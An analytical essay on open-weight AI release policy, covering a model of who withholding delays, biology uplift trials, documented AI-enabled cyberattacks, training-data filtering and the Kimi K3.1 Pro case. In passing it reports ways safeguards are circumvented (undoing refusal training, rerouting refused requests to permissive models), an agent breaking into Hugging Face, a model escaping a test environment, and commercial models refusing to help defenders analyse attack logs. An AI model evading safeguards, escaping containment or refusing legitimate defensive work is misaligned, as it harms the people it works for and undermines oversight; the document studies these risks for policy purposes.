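The case where N is negative matters most for the futility argument. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, as step 4 more or less assumes, withholding this one does nothing to stop that state, so H drops out of the calculation. Only N remains, and if it is negative, controlled access is still the better choice.

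### The simulation

Commey also compares four policies in a more detailed model, in which harm rises at an increasing rate as attackers' lead over defenders grows. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model or screens its users. A defender-first window gives selected defenders the model before the public gets it. Under safeguarded open release, the developer publishes the weights with safeguards that a skilled user can remove. Under minimally restricted release, the developer publishes the weights with few or no safeguards.

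The simulation runs 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as how fast each group finds substitutes and how much damage low-resource attackers do. The table shows how often each policy comes out best under the paper's main ranges for those inputs and under wider ranges.

| Policy | Best in (main ranges) | Best in (wide ranges) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open release | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
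| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted release | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages, including the 43.6% for open release, are not the probabilities that each policy is right. The results also vary considerably with the input ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of the settings with narrow ranges and in almost a third with wide ones. In 6.9% of the main settings, the two best policies are practically tied.

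The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access is best in 25.3% of settings in the quarter where well-resourced attackers are slowest relative to defenders, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they are fastest. Misuse by low-resource attackers matters much more. Controlled access is best in only 2.5% of settings where this misuse is lowest, but in 38.2% where it is highest. The benefits of openness also have a large effect. As they rise from the lowest quarter to the highest, the share of settings where controlled access is best falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. Arguments about restriction that focus on what states and rich criminals can do therefore focus on one of the less important inputs, at least within these ranges.

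### Where the model is too simple

In Commey's model, an actor who has waited three years is no more likely to find a substitute next month than one who has just started looking. At the baseline rate, 16% of defenders have a substitute within three months, and 12% still lack one after three years. Real waits are probably less spread out, because costs fall over time and a single publication can end many people's wait at once. If so, the model understates how well restriction works at first and overstates how long its effect lasts.

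The model also treats actors' searches as independent, an assumption that is hardest to defend for open weights. If Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a comparable AI model, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, including those who could never have found one on their own. A near-zero rate for low-resource attackers therefore assumes that nobody else publishes one.

Suppose a rival publishes an equivalent model that every group can use, after six months on average (a rate of 2 a year), and the paper's rates cover only each group's other routes to a substitute. Each group's gain from the original release is then multiplied by e^(−2t). After a year, low-resource attackers gain 0.14q instead of nearly q, defenders 0.07q and well-resourced attackers 0.05q. Low-resource attackers are still affected most, though much less than without the rival's release. After three months they would still gain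 0.61q, so the value of withholding depends largely on what people do in the first few months.

A shared source also makes it less likely that attackers will have the capability while defenders lack it. If everyone searches independently at the baseline rates, the chance that a given well-resourced attacker has it after a year and a given defender doesn't is about 30%. Adding the shared source lowers that chance to 4%.

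Skilled attackers also supply less skilled ones. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that skilled criminals would sell AI hacking tools as a service to novices. Every such sale raises the novices' λ, so delaying a few skilled suppliers may also delay many of their customers.

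The main model assumes that an actor has either an adequate substitute or nothing. People often have an AI model that is good enough for only part of the job, or one that they can't fully use. For example, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips. Commey tests delays between publication and use, and finds that immediate safeguarded release is better than giving defenders access first only if defenders can start using the model sooner than well-resourced attackers.

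Defenders can also lack the capability they need even when they have an account with a closed developer. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused, and one incident can't establish how often this happens.

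No one has measured λ for any of these groups. The open-weight lag is a poor proxy because it measures when a comparable model appears, not when a particular criminal or hospital can use it.

### Attackers between rich and poor

The model, like the futility argument, divides attackers into two groups, but security agencies and researchers usually distinguish more. In January 2024 the NCSC sorted those behind cyberattacks into three classes. The highest consisted of highly capable states. The middle one combined capable states, companies that sell to states and organised criminal groups, and the lowest included less-skilled hackers for hire.

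The research organisation RAND sorts attackers into five classes by how much they can spend on a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies these classes to the theft of AI developers' methods.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
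| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

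Classes 4 and 5 fit the futility argument's description of a well-resourced attacker, and class 1 fits its description of a poor one. Class 3 is harder to place because it could afford to rent the 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3 but not to buy them. Buying them would cost about $2.6 million at the $40,000 that Zhang gives for an Nvidia H100. Renting 64 chips would cost about $2,800 a day at $1.80 an hour each, the price that Kapoor and colleagues quote for an older chip in early 2024. Even class 2 could afford that for a short time. Classes 2 and 3 can therefore run a large open model once somebody publishes it, but they could not train one.

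The NCSC took a similar view in 2025, expecting only highly capable states to have the money, data and expertise to exploit AI fully in advanced cyber operations. It thought most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models. Step 4 is that actors with capital get a dangerous capability early whatever any one developer does, so it is most convincing for a small number of states. A rich criminal group may also get the capability early, but mainly because some developer has released it.

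λ therefore depends partly on developers' choices. A single company deciding whether to publish can reasonably treat its rivals' releases as given. But if all the leading open-weight developers held back, λ would fall for everyone in the middle, and withholding would delay many more attackers than when one company acts alone.

Defenders differ as much as attackers do in how long restrictions delay them. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that keep up and a large number that don't. A big bank may find a substitute for a restricted model as quickly as a criminal group does, while a small hospital may wait years.

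Money is also a crude way to rank attackers. Zhang describes them by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. One example is a radicalised microbiologist who works alone, has less than $1,000 and can use a university laboratory. Another is a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million, good technical skills and little knowledge of their target. The microbiologist is much poorer but already has the knowledge that a novice would want from a model, and might need a model mainly for planning. The criminals might need one to research their victims. Whether an older or smaller model is an adequate substitute depends on what kind of help the attacker needs.

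Terrorism is usually cheap. In a study Zhang cites of 40 plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. Judged by budget alone, most terrorists are low-resource attackers, but Aum Shinrikyo could have outspent a class 4 operation.

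In a set of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about half involved more than three months of preparation and a quarter more than nine. An attacker who plans for nine months could wait for the next open-weight release without much change to the schedule, but one who acts within days has to use whatever is available.

Developers' safety policies are often vague about whom they are meant to stop. Zhang read 12 companies' policies and found that several used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The start-up Magic was more specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no descriptions of attackers, though they can't correct a misjudgement by withdrawing a released model.

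## How much harm comes from attackers with little money?

If withholding a model mainly delays people who can't pay for a substitute, the benefit of withholding it depends on how much harm those people would do during the delay. Each of them is much less likely to succeed than a state or a large criminal group, but there are far more of them.

### Counting the harm

Suppose a group contains N attackers. Each has a yearly chance p of carrying out a successful attack, and each success does damage D. The expected harm from the group in a year is then

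N × p × D.

A dangerous capability raises p from p₀ to p₁, which adds N × (p₁ − p₀) × D to the yearly harm. Delaying the group's access by four months averts a third of that added harm. For low-resource attackers, v(L) is the harm that each month of delay averts, which is a twelfth of the added yearly harm.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Group | Attackers | Yearly chance without the capability | Yearly chance with it | Extra attacks a year |
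|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced | 5 | 2% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Low-resource | 5,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.45 |

Nine-tenths of the extra attacks come from the low-resource group, although each of its members is 300 times less likely to succeed. Delaying this group by four months prevents an expected 0.15 attacks (0.45 × 4/12).

The ranking reverses if an attack by a well-resourced group does 100 times as much damage. If one low-resource attack counts as one unit of damage, the capability then adds 5 units a year through the well-resourced groups and 0.45 through the others. The two amounts would be equal at a ratio of nine. The four-month delay still averts 0.15 units, but at a ratio of 100, delaying the well-resourced groups by 11 days would avert just as much. A developer who believed these figures might do more good by protecting its weights from theft than by screening its customers.

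We can learn little about p from past attacks when it is this small. Without the capability, the 5,000 low-resource attackers would carry out about one attack every 20 years. With it, they would carry out about one every two years, and there would still be a 61% chance of no attacks in the first year. A year without an attack after a risky release is therefore weak evidence that the release was safe.

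It also helps to split p into the chance that someone tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Trials can measure how much a model helps an attempt succeed, but they provide almost no evidence about how likely someone is to try.

### Trials with novices in biology

Novices do much better with AI on biology problems that they can solve at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and found the fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so this comparison may overstate how well the novices did. The models often did better alone than with a novice directing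 them, so people with more practice at using AI would probably have gained more.

Laboratory work is harder to learn from a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of such learning, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus, using a harmless stand-in. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

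Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even ten successes with AI against five without would not have been statistically significant.

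Most earlier trials were smaller still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists several. A 2024 comparison of 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts that year both found no significant benefit from AI. In a later trial, Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold.

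The laboratory result may already be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one task, 56 people in the AI group had seemed to plan correctly, but the reviewers found that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41% instead of 21%, and lack of practical skill may explain fewer of the failures than it first seemed. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

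Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody knows yet whether AI-biology trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the trial setting.

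A survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives some indication of how much a larger effect would matter. The respondents were 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing the results of the laboratory trial, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Respondents also gave a median 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered again after learning the trial results, the median was 0.2%.

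The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was then 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in the success rate made the estimated risk two to three times as high. This smaller increase is reasonable because the definition includes laboratory accidents and most people who could make a weapon don't want to.

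### Money without enough skill

The futility argument depends on the premise that actors with capital get dangerous capabilities early. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a counterexample. It was rich and had its own laboratories and scientifically trained members. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but as far as anyone knows, those attempts killed nobody.

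The cult did more harm with the nerve agent sarin, on which it spent roughly $69 million. Its attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands, a toll far below what the cult had hoped for.

If Aum mainly lacked good technical advice, a capable AI model could have made it much more dangerous, and withholding such a model would have delayed a rich attacker. But the cult also worked secretly and in a hurry, and advice alone wouldn't have changed that. We can't tell which problem mattered most from a single case that predates the spread of the internet. The case does show that an attacker's budget is a poor guide to p, at least in biology.

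### Who uses AI for cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks are the best-documented misuse of AI. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. They can't say whether it has made attacks more frequent or severe overall, partly because better detection also raises the recorded numbers. They think AI has contributed only modestly to the growth in data theft, but that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without it. Those people add to the number of low-resource attackers in the accounting above. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools, which make it easier for others to become attackers too.

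Well-resourced attackers were the first known to use AI to carry out much of an espionage campaign. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude this way against about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers broke into a small number of their targets.

Within six to nine months, one person was working in much the same way as a state-backed group had in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The operation ran for a month on stolen access keys, so the activist paid nothing for the AI and did not need open weights.

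The same report covers other kinds of attackers. Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole data, including millions of payment card records in one breach, and demanded money not to publish it. A Chinese-speaking team that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state operations had over individuals.

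Amazon found a similar case in early 2026. According to The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*, an attacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. Amazon's researchers called the attacker "low-to-medium-skilled". The campaign succeeded because owners had set up their devices badly, so better basic security would have stopped much of it.

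*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the closest thing to a count. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scores each one for how much risk AI enabled. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack, such as writing malicious software. Only 54 used Claude to move through a network they had already entered, and their risk scores were unusually high.

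An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. If the scores are a fair guide, AI has made it harder to assume that unskilled attackers do little damage. But Anthropic designed the scoring system, and its own model judged the attackers' skill.

None of this evidence yields a value for N or p. Anthropic's case studies are the most notable ones it found, and Guru and colleagues used only accounts with enough detail to analyse. A closed developer also can't see what people do with downloaded models. Outsiders sometimes can, and some have reported attackers using DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used them against Asian organisations. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek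 for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. But the attackers may not have needed to download the models, because DeepSeek also sells online access to them.

### Fake sexual images

Making fake sexual images takes little money or skill, and open models are already the usual tool for it. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images, found that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Offenders could legally download the software and run it on their own computers, where no company could notice or stop them. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, partly because of this loss of oversight.

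Bengio and colleagues consider this kind of abuse well documented but say there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. We can still estimate the harm roughly. Many people attempt it, and almost anyone who tries will succeed. Each act harms far fewer people than a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, but there are a great many acts. States and rich criminal groups commit little of it, so nearly all the benefit of withholding these models would have come from delaying people with few resources. It is too late to withhold the image models already in circulation, but developers can still decide whether to publish better ones.

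### Why strong attackers may matter more

Even under this accounting, v(L) may be small for the most serious harms. The strongest reason to think so is that very few people try to kill on a large scale. A commenter on an online essay about open-weight models recalls that the security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for plots in which terrorists do great damage cheaply. Many entries required no biological weapon, yet terrorists rarely attempt anything like them. Better advice on a difficult method may change little if people who want to kill have ignored easier methods for decades.

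Physical attacks also still cost money. Participants in the laboratory trial had free use of a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, and about 94% still failed to complete the core tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention. Bengio and colleagues list equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures among the remaining barriers, and no model can supply the equipment or materials.

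People with suitable laboratories tend to work for institutions. Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, several with links to a state or its military, though Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. One unauthorised service let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not operate. When Claude refused a request, the service passed it to a competitor's more permissive model. Helping scientists like these a little could matter more than helping thousands of novices a lot, especially if a state programme would do 100 times as much damage as an amateur.

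These points are persuasive for weapons that cause harm only where they are used, such as nerve agents. They are weaker for contagious disease, because the toll depends more on the pathogen than on the attacker's budget. An amateur who succeeded might cause as much damage as a state, and the ratio of 100 in the example could shrink to one. The points about equipment hardly apply to hacking, which requires only a computer and an internet connection.

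The open models now available may well not be the main danger today. They trail the best closed models, and the most serious documented misuse has mostly involved closed ones, although closed developers produced much of that evidence and could see only their own customers. The laboratory trial tested closed models from mid-2025, and leading open models have since passed that level on general tests. The trial would need to be repeated with the open models of late 2026 to show whether its reassuring result holds for them.

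### An estimate of lives lost

The Schneier comment was a reply to *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, an essay written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The essay considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping them closed with good safeguards.

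Nearly all of this harm comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. The essay puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either about 0.33% or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. The essay stresses that the number is very uncertain. It depends on how many moderately competent people want to attempt such an attack, and one widely reported attempt could inspire others.

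The survey of forecasters provides a rough check on the essay's figure of 100,000 expected deaths. The forecasters' estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a fivefold gain from AI. For that increase of 0.4 percentage points to produce 100,000 expected deaths, the average outbreak would have to kill 25 million people, about 250 times the minimum that counted as major. The essay's figure is at the high end of what these forecasts support, but it is not absurd, since a few very large pandemics would dominate the average.

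If nobody else published an equivalent, keeping such a model private for four months would avert about 33,000 deaths in expectation. Delay would be valuable even if the estimate were ten times too high, because it would still avert about 3,300.

Despite these figures, the essay argues that open release at this level of capability is probably worthwhile. It puts the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and says no ordinary economic benefit is large enough to justify them. It argues instead that open release would lower the risk of losing control of much more powerful AI later, because researchers outside the leading companies could examine and retrain capable models, and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a slight reduction would save many lives.

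The reduction would not have to be large. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by 0.00125 percentage points saves 100,000 lives in expectation. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and release could just as easily raise the risk. The essay notes that open models may help outsiders make AI more capable as well as safer. It calls release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and does not advocate it, but it also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against it.

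One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models for research and hold back the large ones, at least until small models could also help with weapons. The author agreed that the benefit to safety research was uncertain but expected researchers to use somewhat larger models in future. Another commenter worried that open release would also help states that can afford a weapons programme but not a frontier model of their own. North Korea, for example, probably can't build a frontier model from scratch but might be able to retrain a published one for weapons work.

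Even according to the essay, open release will probably become harmful once models can speed up AI research by about half or can substantially help experts develop new biological weapons.

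## Do safeguards matter if users can remove them?

Attackers with little money depend on models that others have built, so they face whatever safeguards the developer included. Users can remove most of these from an open model. They can't remove a closed model's safeguards, but they can switch to an open model once a comparable one appears. Both facts weaken safeguards a great deal, but neither makes them useless.

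### What survives publication

The developer of a closed model usually combines several safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It also watches for suspicious patterns of use and closes the accounts of people who break its rules.

Refusals, filters and account bans are each unreliable alone. Skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker banned after three attempts would succeed only 19% of the time. Account bans therefore make refusals and filters more effective, at least against people who can't easily open another account.

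Publishing the weights removes most of this protection:

| Safeguard | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Remains, though further training can add the knowledge back |
| Training to refuse | Remains until someone undoes it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Users can switch them off |
| Monitoring and account bans | Possible only for a company that hosts the model for others |

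People who have a model's weights can undo its refusal training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, explains that such training often suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism that found almost no guardrails on altered open models. Researchers have also tried to make finished models forget dangerous material, but a little further training usually brings it back.

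### Leaving dangerous material out

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data for some of them. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained enough words from a list of suspect terms, 8 to 9% of the total. In a less strict version, a second model checked some of these documents and restored the ones it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

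The researchers tested the models on harmless biology questions that overlap with knowledge useful for weapons. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. They still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Protections that developers add to a finished model typically fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien's intuition, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, is that a model that has never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses.

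O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not much training, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That would rule out hobbyists and most individual hackers, but not a leading criminal group. Only one group needs to do the work, because if it publishes the retrained model, everyone else gets the missing knowledge free.

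Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. They expect AI to add little in such cases, because a person who can find the document can also read it. This is less reassuring for novices, who may need a model to explain what they have found.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about a 30th for whole-document filtering. It scored close to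 chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, the closest neighbouring subject.

Restoring the filtered model's medical ability took 13 times as much text as restoring it in a model that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning". Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but they also needed proportionally less further training to recover the ability. This is a concern for a model like Kimi K3, which has about 1,500 times as many parameters.

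*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that had a smaller effect. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points), with no significant loss elsewhere. One of the other filters Chen and colleagues tried slightly raised the score on the hazardous-knowledge test. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much text rather than too little, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

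Companies disclose little about how they filter the training data of the models they release. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open gpt-oss models, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found a form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Outsiders can't easily tell why it was ineffective without knowing how much text OpenAI removed. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such details.

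Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an altered version could become by retraining the larger model as an attacker might. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" risk level in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Developers can run this kind of test before deciding whether to publish a model.

Filtering seems to work best on large bodies of precise knowledge, such as a branch of biology, and much less well on general tendencies, such as producing offensive text. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, and a model that is good at programming already has some of them.

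### The Kimi K3.1 Pro case

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of a leading open model. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

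| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the material left in | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3. The version with the material left in beat Kimi K3 by 57 points, and the removal reduced that lead by only about a sixth.

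Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had traced the improvement to security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. Most of the skill remained, so ordinary coding practice probably supplied much of it.

The removal also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the training that follows the first and largest stage), so it started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned. Filtering from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might have achieved more, but it would probably also have made the model worse at programming, which few developers would accept.

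The case shows that an open developer will sometimes hold back on its own. Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability and published the size of the loss. Maier reports that the company does not want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that it says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot's motives may be mixed. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment, and that the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. If those pressures influenced the decision, open developers respond to pressure, which people who call safety efforts futile tend to overlook.

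But Moonshot's restraint is modest. A company that only promises to stay behind the best closed models can release a model with any level of hacking ability once closed models have had it for long enough. Attackers also had DeepSeek's open model, which scored 85.7%. If they would have used the best open model available, Moonshot's decision lowered their score by about 5 points rather than 9.5. We also can't tell from the release-day scores how easily further training could restore what Moonshot removed.

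### When a removable safeguard pays

A safeguard that skilled users can remove may still stop people who lack the skill or don't want to make the effort. It also hinders honest users, such as a security analyst who needs the model to examine malicious code. Commey's model gives a condition under which the benefit of a safeguard outweighs this burden.

In slightly simplified notation, let m be the yearly harm from casual misuse of a model without safeguards, and a the share of that harm that safeguards deter. Let B be the yearly harm that defenders could prevent with the unrestricted model, and f the share of this benefit that they lose to friction. Skilled attackers drop out of the comparison because they remove the safeguards and get the same help either way. The safeguards are worth having when

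a × m > f × B.

Safeguards are worthwhile when the misuse they deter would do more harm than the lost defensive work would have prevented. The full condition in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also subtracts any other benefits users lose and adds any reduction in irreversible losses.

Commey's illustrative values are 0.62 for a, the share of casual misuse that safeguards deter, and 0.13 for f, the share of their benefit that defenders lose. Researchers still need to measure both shares. With these values, safeguards are worthwhile if the harm from casual misuse (m) is more than 0.13/0.62, or 21%, of the harm defenders could prevent (B). At the least favourable ends of Commey's main ranges, where safeguards deter 30% of casual misuse and defenders lose 25% of their benefit, m has to be more than 83% of B.

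Removable safeguards probably deter a smaller share of misuse over time, as skilled people publish copies of models without them. But a casual user still has to know about such a copy and find a way to run it, so these safeguards may deter more misuse of a very large model than of one that runs on a home computer.

### After an unprotected equivalent arrives

A closed model's safeguards are harder to avoid, but attackers may be able to switch to an open model instead. Suppose a closed model refuses to help with an attack, and an open model that can help just as well appears a few months later. Until then, the safeguards protect against any attacker who has no other substitute. Afterwards, they protect only against attackers who would not switch.

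The share of attacks that a closed model's safeguards prevent depends on how many attackers switch to an open model once an equivalent one is available. Suppose the safeguards completely stop a group of attackers from using the closed model, and an equivalent open model appears after four months. If all of them switch immediately, the safeguards prevent 4/24, or 17%, of the attacks that the group would otherwise have made with the model over two years. If a fifth of them never switch, the safeguards prevent (4 + 0.2 × 20)/24, or 33%. If half never switch, they prevent 58%.

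The evidence on whether users switch models is mixed. The activist who used Claude against European political parties could have tried an open model, as could the hundreds of people whose accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Some may have stayed for convenience, but others may have wanted the stronger model and would leave once an open one was good enough. Switching can also be effortless, as it was for the scientists who reached Claude through an unauthorised service.

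Open models take time to match each new closed model, so safeguards on closed models still limit misuse of the newest abilities, even as they become less effective against misuse of older ones. Monitoring also provides much of the public evidence about how attackers use AI, though it will provide less as attackers move to downloaded models. The older abilities remain dangerous, and the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder, calls the risk from open models' hacking skills "persistent and irreversible".

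Safeguards still hinder defenders, as when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in. OpenAI later found that one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. The attacking agent therefore worked with fewer restrictions than the people investigating it. Commey cautions that this doesn't show that publishing more models would have prevented the break-in.

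The condition for removable safeguards also applies here. If only a fifth of casual attackers stay with the closed model, the share of misuse that safeguards deter falls from 62% to about 12%. With f still at 0.13, the safeguards would be worthwhile only if casual misuse did at least slightly more harm than defenders could prevent. But f may also fall, because defenders can switch too. Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to switch, but a small hospital might not.

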